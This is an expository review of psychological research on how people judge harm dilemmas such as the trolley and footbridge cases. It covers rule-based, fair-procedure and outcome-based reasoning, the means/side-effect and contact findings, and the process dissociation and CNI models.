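# How people combine rules, fair procedures and outcomes when judging harm

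## Three ways of judging a harmful choice

A *harm dilemma* is a choice in which every option leaves someone harmed or wronged, or in which preventing one harm requires causing another. The administrator of an overwhelmed hospital faces one when she decides which patients will go without treatment. Philosophers have long argued about how people should make such choices, and psychologists study how people actually make them. Both groups repeatedly consider rules that forbid certain acts, procedures that would make a decision fair, and the results of the act. The question also matters to designers of artificial agents, which are systems that choose actions without step-by-step human direction, such as robots, driverless cars and language models with tools, because these systems may face harm dilemmas too.

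A rescue worker is standing at a sluice gate in a flooding valley. The water is heading down the main channel towards five campers who cannot climb out in time. If she opens the gate, the water will run down a side channel instead and drown one camper there. She cannot warn anybody and has no other option. May she open the gate?

Someone who uses *rule-based reasoning* checks whether the act breaks a norm. The answer depends largely on how the norm is worded. Opening the gate breaks the norm "Do not kill", since the diverted water will kill the lone camper. But it does not break "Do not use one person as a tool for saving others", because the rescue would work just as well if the side channel were empty.

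Someone who uses *procedure-based reasoning* asks whether a fair way of deciding, real or imagined, led to the act or would have approved it. The rescuer has no time for a vote, so she must imagine one. Suppose the six campers had settled the matter the night before, without knowing who would sleep where. Each would have a five in six chance of drowning with the gate shut and a one in six chance with it open, so all six would have reason to agree to open it. Other procedures can give different answers. If the campers bargain after they know their places, the one in the side channel has no reason to agree. A coin toss would give everyone an even chance of surviving, and Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, thought the philosopher John Taurek might demand one in a very similar case.

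Someone who uses *outcome-based reasoning* judges this particular act by the harms and benefits it produces. One death is better than five, so the rescuer should open the gate. A fuller count would include injuries, grief and whatever the water destroys, but the person would still consider only harms and benefits.

Each kind of reasoning has a counterpart in moral philosophy. *Deontology* is the family of theories that judge acts by duties, rights and prohibitions, and hold that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the better outcome. Thomson borrows Ronald Dworkin's phrase that rights "trump" utilities, meaning that a gain in total welfare does not by itself justify infringing someone's right.

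*Contractualism*, in the broad sense, is the family of theories that judge acts by what the people affected would agree to under suitable conditions. Contractualists disagree about the conditions. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025) describes the main versions. John Rawls has people choose principles without knowing their own place in society, David Gauthier has self-interested people make a bargain that benefits them all, and T. M. Scanlon looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

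*Consequentialism* is the family of theories that judge acts by results alone. Utilitarianism, the best known of these, adds up everyone's welfare and counts each person equally. In life-and-death choices like the rescuer's, this means counting the lives each option saves, as Bartels (2008) notes in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*.

### The switch and the footbridge

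Much of the experimental work on harm is based on two stories about a runaway trolley. Both derive from a case in Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, in which the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. Foot compared this driver with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing and executing an innocent man, and asked why it is permissible for the driver to turn the tram but not for the judge to have the man killed. In Thomson's version, a passer-by makes the decision instead of the driver.

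In the *switch case*, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people. A bystander can throw a switch to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the *footbridge case*, the bystander is on a bridge over the track, next to a very large man. The only way to stop the trolley is to push him into its path, which will kill him and save the five. Researchers usually add details to rule out other possibilities. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (Jiang and Harvey, 2025) specifies that the side track does not rejoin the main track, and that the bystander does not weigh enough to stop the trolley with his or her own body.

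The same number of people are killed and saved in both stories, yet people judge them differently. Thomson reported that everyone she informally polled rejected the push. *Virtual Morality* (2016) summarizes the experimental record as showing that most people approve of the switch and most disapprove of the push. Jiang and Harvey cite a comparison of 42 countries in which participants in every country ranked the trolley cases in the same order, although those in Eastern countries accepted the sacrifice less readily than those in Western ones.

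Both stories concern death. Jiang and Harvey also gave their 94 English participants versions in which the train would cause severe but not life-changing injury, and found no sign that the less serious harm changed the answers. The same was true of their Chinese participants.

### Resembling a theory without holding it

Psychologists often call approval of the sacrifice "utilitarian" and refusal "deontological". These labels classify answers rather than the people who give them. Conway and Kahane agree on this in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, though they disagree about the value of trolley research.

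Conway grants that the labels reflect real differences among philosophers. In a sample of 273 people with a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy, consequentialists endorsed sacrificial harm more often than deontologists and virtue ethicists (who start from character). But he argues that it doesn't follow that any layperson who endorses the sacrifice must be a utilitarian. People high in psychopathic traits also accept sacrificial harm more often, and a weak aversion to hurting others explains that without any devotion to the general welfare. Kahane adds that utilitarians typically ask people to give up a great deal for distant strangers, and willingness to push a man off a bridge is poor evidence that someone would give up their own income.

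Most people's answers also fit badly with either theory in its strict form. Bartels observes that someone who followed a broad ban on intentional killing might reject both the switch and the push, while someone who only counted lives would accept both. Most people accept the switch and reject the push. A subtler deontology can explain this pattern. Thomson, for example, argues that the push infringes a serious right of the large man's, while turning a trolley infringes nobody's. But it would be odd to assume that every participant who shares her verdicts also holds her theory of rights.

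The psychological claim is therefore more modest than the philosophical one. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues describe "action-based", "welfare-based" and "agreement-based" mechanisms, mental processes that respond to the same features of a case as the three theories do. The mechanisms match the theories only loosely. For instance, most psychological models of welfare-based judgment assume that people give extra weight to themselves, their families and their friends, which many consequentialists would not allow.

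### Where the categories blur

A rule can be justified by its results. Consequentialists can treat "do not kill" as a good rule of thumb that people should break when doing so would clearly do more good. Some psychologists have made a parallel claim about the mind, that people follow rules because doing so approximates working out what maximizes welfare, with less effort. Levine and colleagues agree that rules save effort but think they approximate what people would agree to if they could negotiate. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of all three theories pick out the same principles. The ways of reasoning are still distinct, because a person who checks an act against a norm is reasoning from a rule at that moment, whatever justifies the norm.

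The distinction between rules and outcomes also differs from the distinction between general policies and particular acts, because people can look closely at a single act and still care about something other than its results. Intention is the standard example. Foot points out that if the man on the track survived by finding a foothold in the tunnel wall, the tram driver would not climb down and kill him with a crowbar. But the judge needs his victim dead, and would have to find another way if the man proved hard to hang. Foot herself ended up explaining the difference by the duty not to injure, which she took to be stricter than the duty to help. Levine and colleagues list other such features that people respond to, including whether the agent acted or merely refrained, and whether the harm came through bodily contact. They count responses to all of these as action-based judgment, even when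 an emotional reaction causes the judgment and the person has no explicit rule in mind.

"Procedure" is the loosest of the three words. It covers real procedures, such as a lottery, a vote or an act of consent, as well as imagined ones. The imagined ones are *virtual bargaining* (working out the deal that the affected people would strike), *universalization* (asking what would happen if everyone who wanted to do the same felt free to), and choosing without knowing one's own position. Universalization is awkward to classify because it traces back to Immanuel Kant, the usual example of a deontologist, who proposed that people act only on principles they could will as universal laws. Levine and colleagues count him among the contractualists because of this proposal.

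Real and imagined procedures can also lead to different conclusions. In another of Thomson's cases, a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up one healthy young man for his organs. The surgeon asks, and the young man declines. Nearly everyone concludes from his refusal that the surgeon must not operate. Yet if the six had chosen beforehand without knowing who would fall ill, each would have cut their risk of death from five in six to one in six by agreeing to the operation, by the same arithmetic as the campers'. A contractualist can resist this conclusion, for example by having people choose general principles for medicine instead of one-off deals. Still, the claim that a fair procedure would allow an act is incomplete unless it specifies the procedure.

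Real procedures can create rules, too. Thomson imagines a mayor who invites hospital patients to picnic on a disused track and promises them that no trolley will ever come down it. She thinks the mayor clearly must not turn a trolley onto a picnicker to save five workmen, because his promise gave the picnicker a right against him. Some people disagreed, which surprised her.

Researchers disagree about how to sort the evidence into these categories. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd objects that Levine and colleagues exaggerate how many everyday judgments the deontological and consequentialist accounts cannot easily explain. He thinks they also play down the judgments that agreement explains badly, such as those about nonhuman animals and people not yet born.

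### How researchers study these judgments

Most of the evidence comes from *vignettes*, short written stories that end in a question. Vignettes are cheap and let researchers change one detail at a time without harming anyone. People's answers depend partly on whether they are asked to judge an act or to say whether they would do it. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) gave 240 students a set of moral dilemmas and asked about each one, "Is it acceptable to…?" and then "Would you…?" The probability of a utilitarian answer was 0.43 for the judgment and 0.51 for the choice, so some students said they would do what they had just called unacceptable.

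Jiang and Harvey found a gap in the opposite direction, but they asked a different judgment question. Their participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the act morally acceptable, and those estimates were higher than the participants' own stated likelihood of acting. Both results can be true if people are more willing to do the act than to call it acceptable, but less willing to do it than they think others are to call it acceptable.

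People's choices and their judgments of acceptability also respond to different things. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* (2024) compared bare questions with questions that followed a full story. The story made participants more willing to choose the sacrifice but didn't change how acceptable they judged it. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* (2022) reports that making the sacrifice more plausible in a Covid triage vignette again changed choices but not judgments. A finding about what people judge acceptable is therefore weak evidence about what they would choose.

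People may not do what they say they would, so some researchers study choices with real consequences. Tassy and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants agreed to inflict more pain on someone than they had judged acceptable. Other researchers use economic games, in which participants divide real money and lose whatever they give away. Games capture behaviour better than stories do, but the harm in them is usually a smaller payment, which is much less serious than a drowning.

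Kahane doubts that trolley vignettes reveal much about moral choice in general. People also agonize over whether to keep a promise that will hurt a third party, or whether to take a cruise instead of giving the money to charity, and nobody has shown that the psychology of trolley cases applies to these choices. Conway replies that sacrificial choices are common: police officers use force, judges sentence dangerous offenders, and teachers fail students to protect a standard. His examples make the structure of trolley cases seem less unusual, but they don't show that people think about a failing grade the way they think about a death.

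A more basic problem with every vignette that ends in a single yes or no is that different reasons can produce the same answer. A participant who answers yes to the switch case may have counted lives, or she may accept a rule against killing with an exception for redirecting an existing danger. She may also have imagined that all six people would have agreed to the policy in advance, or she may simply feel little reluctance to hurt anyone. A "no" is just as ambiguous, because someone who dislikes intervening in anything will look like a deontologist. In the standard stories, saving more lives always requires acting, so, as *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (2025) explains, a preference for better outcomes is confounded with a general readiness to act.

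Comparing the switch with the footbridge does not fix this, because the two stories differ in several ways. The push involves bodily contact, uses the victim as the means of rescue, and endangers a man who was standing safely on a bridge. To separate the kinds of reasoning, researchers have to independently vary the features that matter to each. They can change the number of lives at stake, change whether the act breaks a norm, add a vote, or change how many other people want to do the same thing, while holding the other features constant. Some researchers give each participant many such stories and fit a statistical model to the answers, which can estimate a person's sensitivity to norms separately from their sensitivity to outcomes.

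## Rules against causing harm

People who condemn a harmful act often can't state the rule it broke, so psychologists infer the rule from how people's judgments change between stories that differ in one feature. In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested three candidate rules this way. The *action principle* is that causing harm by acting is worse than letting the same harm happen. The *intention principle* is that harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. The *contact principle* is that harming someone by touching them is worse than harming them without touching them.

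The participants were 332 visitors to a website, mostly from the United States, Canada and Britain. They rated 32 short stories about life and death on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") through 4 ("permissible") to 7 ("obligatory"). The stories included 18 matched pairs, six for each principle. Participants then had to justify the difference between their ratings for some of the pairs that they had rated in line with a principle. The researchers counted a justification as sufficient if it named a factual difference between the stories that could account for the ratings.

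Four of the stories involve a boxcar rolling towards five people. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man from a footbridge into the boxcar's path, so that his body slows it and the five survive. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from dropping but doesn't, and the five survive in the same way. Dennis pulls a lever that redirects the boxcar onto a side track and also happens to drop a man in front of it. Frank pushes the man off the footbridge himself. Comparing Evan with Jeff tests the action principle, comparing him with Dennis tests the intention principle, and comparing him with Frank tests the contact principle.

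| | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in the boxcar pair (points) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| Range across all six pairs (points) | 0.26–1.69 | 0.24–1.12 | 0.10–1.07 |
| Sufficient justifications | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Unsure how to justify the difference | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied that the difference mattered morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |

The average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and only one difference, in a contact pair, was small enough to be due to chance. But most of the differences were modest. May (2014), in *Moral Judgment and Deontology*, warns that a fine-grained scale can pick up small differences without revealing much about the line between right and wrong. The ratings for Evan and Dennis differ by half a point, and a participant could rate them that far apart while thinking that both men did something forbidden. The ratings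 therefore support principles of the form "this is worse than that", which are much weaker than bans.

### Acting and letting harm happen

Participants could usually state the action principle. That fits the idea that they consciously reasoned from it, although Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that people may have worked it out only when asked to justify their judgments.

Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between acting and failing to act affects moral judgment mainly through judgments about causation. On this account, people condemn Evan more than Jeff because they think Evan did more to cause the man's death. An ordinary understanding of causes and a rule against causing harm would be enough to produce this judgment, without a special moral rule about omissions. May suggests a still more general rule, that a bad outcome is worse the more involved the agent is in bringing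 it about.

Some of the evidence for the action principle is flawed because stories that contrast acting with not acting often also contrast touching with not touching, as when one man poisons a victim and another withholds an antidote. The boxcar pair avoids this problem because neither Evan nor Jeff touches anybody.

The effect also depends on how people compare the options. Bartels asked participants about policies that would damage a natural resource to prevent greater damage to it. When participants judged the options side by side, the total damage affected their approval, but whether the damage was done or allowed did not. Losing a natural resource is much less serious than losing a life, so the finding may not apply to killing. But it suggests that people sometimes drop the action principle when they can see that following it leads to more damage.

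### Means and side effects

Intentions clearly matter in one simple sense. May describes an experiment by Liane Young and colleagues in which people read about Grace, who puts a white substance in her friend's coffee. People tend to judge her act wrong when she believes the substance is poison but it is really sugar, even though the friend is fine, and permissible when she believes it is sugar but it is really poison, even though the friend dies.

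The intention principle is subtler, because Evan and Dennis both know that a man will die. Evan needs the man's body to slow the boxcar, while Dennis doesn't need anyone to be on the side track. This distinction is the core of the *doctrine of double effect*, which Catholic thinkers in particular have used to argue that it is sometimes permissible to cause a death as a side effect when causing it as a means would be wrong.

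Most participants couldn't explain why they had judged the two kinds of harm differently. Some said they must have pressed the wrong button, and some made up facts that the story ruled out. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people apply the intention principle intuitively, without being able to put it into words.

Later evidence suggests the principle is weaker than that. The footbridge and switch cases are a poor test because they also differ in physical contact. A better test compares two cases in which the trolley is diverted onto a side track that loops back towards the five people. In *Loop*, only the body of a large man on the side track can stop the trolley from killing them. In *Man-in-Front*, a heavy object behind the man would stop the trolley anyway, so his death is a side effect. In a large online study led by Marc Hauser, 56% of participants judged the diversion permissible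 in Loop and 72% in Man-in-Front. The same study found a far larger gap between the footbridge case (12%) and the switch case (85%).

Other researchers found no gap between the looping cases. In *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, Feltz and May (2017) report that Aaron Zimmerman found 89% approval of both cases and that May found 77% in unpublished data. Wording may partly explain why the results differ. In an early version by John Mikhail, Loop referred to the man as a "heavy object" and Man-in-Front did not, which could have made diverting the trolley onto him sound more callous in Loop.

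Feltz and May pooled 101 studies with 24,058 participants. Some of the studies concerned bodily injury, lost money or damaged property instead of death. In studies where separate groups used a scale to rate harm inflicted as a means or as a side effect, the average ratings differed by 0.87 standard deviations. In studies with yes-or-no answers, the odds of permitting the harm were about five times higher when it was a side effect. But the distinction made much less difference when the agent didn't touch the victim.

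People also seem ready to abandon the intention principle when they notice themselves using it. In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right* (Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues, 2016), participants who considered the switch and footbridge cases together instead of separately rejected the intention principle and embraced others, including utilitarianism. May worries that participants who see both halves of a contrast may guess what the researchers want and supply it. If that were the main effect of seeing both cases, considering them together should have widened the gap between judgments of the two.

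### Touching the victim

Contact produced the largest difference of the three in the boxcar stories. Participants were fairly good at identifying it, but many then rejected it. One explained that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, but admitted that this view was "hard to justify now". Cushman and colleagues infer that contact first influences people's intuitions, and that people notice this afterwards and decide contact is morally irrelevant. Someone who had consciously reasoned from a rule about touching would have little reason to reject it a few minutes later.

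People might object to something other than contact itself. Joshua Greene and colleagues proposed *personal force*, which is force that the agent's own muscles generate and that directly affects the victim. Pushing the man with a pole involves personal force without skin touching skin, while dropping him through a trapdoor does not involve personal force. As May reports, participants in the group's experiment were less likely to permit the killing when it required personal force. The effect also depended on whether the agent intended the harm. Another candidate is *battery*, a legal concept that covers harmful contact or any other invasion of someone's body without consent. Steering a trolley into somebody can be battery even if the agent is far away. Contact, personal force and battery overlap so much in the usual stories that researchers have not yet worked out which one matters.

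### Four factors in one set of dilemmas

Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, revised 46 dilemmas from earlier experiments so that researchers could study several features at once. In all of them, the agent can kill someone to save a larger number of people. The dilemmas differ on four factors:

- *Personal force*: whether the agent carries out the killing directly or only starts a process that leads to it. (This is broader than Greene's definition.)
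- *Benefit recipient*: whether the agent's own life is among those at stake.
- *Evitability*: whether the victim could otherwise have lived. A patient whom the agent throws from a failing helicopter would have died in the crash anyway.
- *Intentionality*: whether the agent uses the victim as a means. In one story the agent uses someone's body to break through burning debris. In another, the agent forces open a hatch to let in oxygen, and the hatch falls on someone's head.

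The researchers gave the dilemmas to 43 Spanish-speaking students, who answered questions of the form "Do you do this?" on a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes). The answers therefore show what the students said they would do, not what they judged permissible.

All four factors affected students' willingness to kill. Average willingness was higher when the killing was impersonal (4.72) than when it was personal (4.07), and higher when the victim was doomed anyway (4.63) than when the victim could have lived (4.15). Students were less willing to kill as a means (4.24) than as a side effect (4.55), and slightly more willing when their own life was at stake (4.51) than when only other people's lives were (4.28).

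Intention made a clear difference in personal killings, where willingness was 3.81 when the death was a means and 4.33 when it was a side effect. In impersonal killings the figures were 4.66 and 4.77, too close to tell apart. Feltz and May's pooled data show the same pattern, but they include this study, so the two findings aren't independent. Intention made no detectable difference when the victim was going to die anyway. Saving oneself increased willingness only in impersonal killings.

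These comparisons are less controlled than the ones in the boxcar stories. The debris and hatch dilemmas have different plots, so something other than intention might explain why students answered them differently. The researchers also could not include the same number of dilemmas for each of the 16 combinations of factors.

### From a rule to a judgment

Mikhail, a legal scholar, argues that people get from a story to a moral verdict much as they process sentences. A native speaker can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. Similarly, in Mikhail's *moral grammar*, people unconsciously apply principles that they may never have heard anyone express. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) extend the analogy by asking whether an inborn universal grammar lets each child build a particular morality, even if her experience is too limited to account for all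 her judgments.

On this theory, a person first works out what the agent does, what the act causes, and which of its effects are goals, means or side effects. She then uses this to check whether the act falls under a prohibition, such as the one on intentional battery, which covers harm that the agent causes knowingly as well as on purpose. A prohibited act may still be exempt under the doctrine of double effect. Mikhail's version, which Feltz and May quote, requires that the agent directly intend the good effects but neither the prohibited act itself nor the bad effects. The good effects must also outweigh the bad, and there must be no morally better alternative.

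In the switch case, the bystander knows that the trolley will crush the man on the side track, so throwing the switch looks like battery. The exemption applies because hitting him is not part of the plan, five lives outweigh one, and nothing better is available. In the footbridge case, the battery is part of the plan, so the exemption fails even though the same number of people survive. In this theory, outcomes matter only after the act has passed a test about intention.

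Moral grammar explains why people struggle to state the intention principle. Its defenders can also point to similar patterns in very different populations. May cites a study in which children as young as three distinguished the switch from the footbridge. In the 42-country comparison mentioned earlier, people approved of the switch most, Loop less and the push least. A commentary in Daily Nous' *What Is Learned from 70,000 Responses to Trolley Scenarios?* argues that such a robust pattern needs an explanation, and that innate mechanisms might provide one.

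Shared learning could also produce this pattern. Children everywhere have to learn about causes and other people's intentions, and adults everywhere presumably discourage them from hitting. Cushman and Young's results favour this kind of explanation, since they trace the action and intention effects to general ideas about causes and intentions rather than to mechanisms specific to morality. Cushman and colleagues also doubt that a single unconscious mechanism produces all these judgments, because people can state some of the principles but not others.

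*Moral dilemmas and moral rules* (Nichols and Mallon, 2006) gives explicit rules a larger role. Some psychologists had used emotion to explain the trolley judgments, arguing that people reject the push because the thought of it is so upsetting. Nichols and Mallon ran two experiments with versions of the dilemmas that had as little emotional force as possible, and participants still judged the two kinds of act differently. If strong emotion were the whole explanation, the difference should have disappeared. Nichols and Mallon conclude that people also consult rules, and they think a final verdict combines rules, emotional responses, and costs and benefits.

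Christensen and colleagues' data also count against a simple emotional explanation. A separate group of 62 students rated how arousing each dilemma was. Whether the death was a means or a side effect had no overall effect on these ratings, but it did affect other students' willingness to kill. Dilemmas where the agent's own life was at stake were rated more arousing (6.02 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), yet students were more willing to kill in them. This is only moderate evidence, because arousal ratings don't distinguish horror at killing from fear of dying.

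People can quickly apply rules they know consciously. Dual-process theories, which contrast quick intuition with effortful reasoning, have encouraged the assumption that a fast moral judgment can't have come from a conscious rule. Mallon and Nichols reject this assumption in *Dual processes and moral rules*. Someone who knows that stealing is wrong can see almost instantly that taking a stranger's wallet is wrong. The rule can explain her judgment even if she can't say what justifies the rule.

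### When the stakes are very large

Bartels, Bauman and colleagues (2015) observe in *Moral Judgment and Decision Making* that moral rules look rigid. "Thou shalt not kill," for example, doesn't mention how many lives a killing might save. If people treated the rule as absolute, that number wouldn't matter to them.

The number of lives at stake affects whether people think killing is wrong. According to May's summary of Nichols and Mallon's third experiment, few people think it wrong to kill one person violently to save about a billion. In Hauser's online study, only 12% of participants thought it permissible to push one person to his death to save five. The participants and stories differed, but the results are hard to reconcile unless most people stop treating such killing as wrong somewhere between five lives and a billion.

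People who accept a killing when the stakes are high enough may think that the rule against killing no longer applies, or that something outweighs it. In the same experiment, Nichols and Mallon asked separately whether the act broke a moral rule and whether it was wrong, all things considered, and participants distinguished the two. If people's rule were really "do not kill, unless you can save a vast number", a killing that saved a billion wouldn't break it. Someone who says that the killer broke a rule but did nothing wrong, all things considered, therefore seems to have kept the original rule and decided that other considerations outweigh it.

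This resembles *threshold deontology*, the philosophical view that a prohibition holds until enough is at stake to override it. But it also resembles ordinary weighing. Suppose a person gives a fixed weight *w* to the wrong of killing and a value *v* to each life saved. She will approve of killing one person to save *n* others when *n* is greater than *w*/*v*. A believer in a strict threshold could change her answer at the same number. Below that number, each extra life saved makes the killing look less wrong to the person who weighs, but not to the believer in a strict threshold. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask each participant to rate how wrong the act is at many different numbers of lives saved. Group averages would not be enough, because many people with sharp thresholds in different places can together produce a smooth average curve.

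When a catastrophe threatens a billion people, the person killed to prevent it may be one of them. May notes that people are especially unlikely to object to the killing if the victim would otherwise die as well. Christensen and colleagues studied dilemmas with much smaller stakes and found that people were more willing to kill a victim who was already doomed. So some people who accept killing one to save a billion may do so because the victim would die anyway.

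People also make trade-offs when they can't avoid breaking a rule. May describes experiments by Theresa Lopez and colleagues about promises and other commitments. Participants tended to think that a person shouldn't break his own commitment just to help other people keep more of theirs. But if he had to break some of his own commitments, they tended to think he should break as few as possible. They treated the rule mainly as a limit on what each person does, not as a goal of reducing everyone's violations. The differences were sometimes small, and breaking a promise is much less serious than killing someone. Still, the pattern is a reason to distinguish harm dilemmas in which the agent could avoid breaking the rule by doing nothing from those in which every option breaks it.

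## Counting outcomes, and telling them apart from rules

People who accept a killing that saves a billion others seem to be counting lives. The best-known theory of how people do this is the *dual-process theory*, which Joshua Greene and colleagues set out in 2001 and 2004. It holds that the thought of hurting someone quickly triggers an emotional aversion, which inclines people to refuse. Comparing five deaths with one takes slower, deliberate reasoning, which favours the sacrifice. The two responses conflict in the footbridge case. A person who approves of the push may have used reasoning to override a strong aversion, or she may have felt only a weak one.

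The theory predicts that people will give fewer utilitarian answers when something hinders their reasoning, and that people who reason more will give more of them. Some of the evidence fits. Gawronski and Ng (2024) report in *Beyond Trolleyology* that time pressure made utilitarian answers less common in some experiments, and a distracting mental task made them slower. More reflective people also gave more utilitarian answers. In brain scans, Greene's group and others found more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when people gave utilitarian answers. This region supports planning and self-control, but it contributes to so many kinds of thinking that its activity can't show whether someone was counting lives or suppressing horror.

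Other experiments did not find what the theory predicts. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) cites twelve papers in which hindering or encouraging reasoning had the predicted effect on utilitarian judgments and ten in which it did not. One of the ten is by Greene's own group.

Patil and colleagues then looked for the link themselves. They gave standard dilemmas to 1,127 people online and 109 in a laboratory, and measured how well and how willingly they reasoned. On most of the measures, people who scored higher approved of the sacrifice slightly more, but the combined result was inconclusive. A brain-imaging study of 50 people in Italy found that those who made more utilitarian choices had a thicker cortex in part of the right dorsolateral prefrontal region. That fits the theory, but the study was small,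 and the same doubt about what the region was doing applies here.

### Why the standard dilemmas give unclear results

The inconsistent results may come partly from the dilemmas. Someone who accepts a sacrifice in a standard dilemma may care a lot about outcomes, care little about the norm against killing, or prefer acting to doing nothing.

Gawronski and Ng use a reversed footbridge case to show how a preference about acting can mislead researchers. The man is already falling from the bridge, and his body will stop the trolley unless a bystander saves him by grabbing his arm, so saving the five requires doing nothing. Someone who follows a norm of protecting the person in front of her would grab the arm, while someone who dislikes intervening would let the man fall. Both would refuse to push him in the original case, so researchers can't distinguish them using that case alone.

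### Process dissociation

In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced a partial solution called *process dissociation*. Participants judge two kinds of dilemma. In conflict cases, a harmful act would produce the better outcome, so the norm and the outcome favour different answers. In agreement cases, the same act would produce the worse outcome, so both favour refusing. Patil and colleagues give the example of sacrificing animals in experiments, where norm and outcome conflict if the result could be a life-saving drug but agree if it could be a cream that keeps skin smooth.

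The method assumes that outcomes determine a person's answer with probability U. If they don't, the norm determines it with probability D. If neither does, she accepts the harm. This gives two equations:

- Rejection rate in agreement cases = U + (1 − U)D
- Rejection rate in conflict cases = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second from the first leaves U. Dividing the conflict rate by (1 − U) then gives D.

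Suppose Ana rejects 90% of harms in agreement cases and 40% in conflict cases. Her U is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and her D is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Ben rejects 50% of harms in agreement cases and 40% in conflict cases, so his U is 0.1 and his D is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Ana is far more sensitive to outcomes than Ben, who accepts many harms that do no good. They would look equally utilitarian on a standard set of dilemmas, since both accept 60% of the sacrifices.

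Patil and colleagues found a clearer link with reasoning when they used this method. In five studies with 2,125 people in total, they compared U and D with questionnaires about thinking style, tests of reasoning, and computer games that measure planning. In one game, players choose spaceships that take them to planets where they can find treasure. Players who act from habit repeat whatever choice last led to treasure, while those who plan work out what that result implies about the other spaceships.

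People who reasoned more had higher U on average, but reasoning had no detectable average link with D. The first result supports the part of Greene's theory that connects reasoning with outcomes. The second counts against the idea that good reasoners accept sacrifices because they mind harm less.

The support is limited because only some of the individual measures had a statistically significant link with U. The results for D also varied substantially from one measure to another, so the average may hide real links in both directions. Patil and colleagues cite a study by Nick Byrd and Conway in which skill at arithmetic puzzles predicted only U, while skill at logic puzzles predicted both U and D. All of these findings are correlations, so they can't show that reasoning causes anybody to favour better outcomes.

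Process dissociation also does not solve the problem of inaction, because refusing to cause harm always means doing nothing. A participant who refuses to act in every dilemma only because she dislikes getting involved gets a U of 0 and a D of 1, the same scores as a perfect follower of norms.

### The CNI model

Gawronski and colleagues published the *CNI model* (consequences, norms, inaction) in 2017 to separate this dislike of acting from respect for norms. The model needs four versions of each dilemma, in which a norm either forbids or requires an act, and the act does either more good than harm or more harm than good.

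One dilemma is about the director of a hospital in a developing country, where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus. In two versions, the director can give her a drug that will stop the virus from spreading but will kill her because she has an immune deficiency. The norm against killing forbids this. Giving her the drug will save more lives than it takes if the virus is deadly to children and the elderly, but not if it only causes stomach cramps. In the other two versions, the student will die unless the director sends her home for treatment, which risks spreading the virus. A norm of saving people in danger requires the director to send her. Doing so does more good than harm if the virus only causes cramps, but more harm than good if it is deadly.

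The model describes each answer as the end of a path through a tree:

1. With probability C, consequences decide. The person acts if acting does more good than harm, and otherwise does nothing.
2. If consequences don't decide, norms do with probability N. The person acts if a norm requires it and does nothing if a norm forbids it.
3. If norms don't decide either, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

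An I of 0.5 means no general preference for action or inaction, and a higher value means a preference for inaction. The table gives the probability of doing nothing in each version, with an example in which C = 0.2, N = 0.3 and I = 0.5. A "beneficial" act does more good than harm.

| Version | Probability of inaction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids a beneficial act | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.52 |
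| A norm forbids a harmful act | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.72 |
| A norm requires a beneficial act | (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.28 |
| A norm requires a harmful act | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.48 |

In the example, the person judges by consequences 20% of the time. She judges by norms in 30% of the remaining 80%, which is 24% of the time. The last 56% splits evenly between doing nothing and acting by default, 28% each. When a norm forbids a beneficial act, she does nothing if she judges by norms (24%) or defaults to inaction (28%), for a total of 52%. When the forbidden act is harmful, she also does nothing if she judges by consequences (20%), which raises the total to 72%.

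Researchers work backwards from the four observed rates to the three parameters. Making the act harmful instead of beneficial raises inaction from 0.52 to 0.72, so C is 0.2. Changing the norm from requiring a beneficial act to forbidding one raises inaction from 0.28 to 0.52. This difference of 0.24 equals (1 − C)N, so N is 0.24/0.8 = 0.3. The rate of 0.28 equals (1 − C)(1 − N)I, or 0.56I, so I is 0.5.

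Researchers can check the model because there are four rates and only three unknowns. Changing the consequences should have the same effect on inaction whether a norm forbids the act or requires it. If it doesn't, the model will fit badly. Gawronski and Ng report that the model has fit adequately, with few exceptions.

The parameters have narrower meanings than their names suggest. N measures whether people avoid causing immediate harm to a particular person and act to prevent such harm. It doesn't cover other norms, such as those about promises or equal treatment. Gawronski and Ng also stress that all three parameters describe patterns of answers, not thoughts, so a high N doesn't mean someone was consciously thinking about a norm, and a high C doesn't mean they did a calculation.

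### What the model has found

Gawronski and Ng's review covers 67 studies with 16,532 participants, many of them students or paid online volunteers. The dilemmas draw on real controversies about torture, ransom payments, assisted suicide, organ transplants and untested vaccines, and most of the harms they involve are deaths.

People's sensitivity to consequences (C) and to norms (N) seems fairly stable. When a group took the test twice, a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N. The correlation was only 0.41 for the preference for inaction (I), so findings about that preference are less certain.

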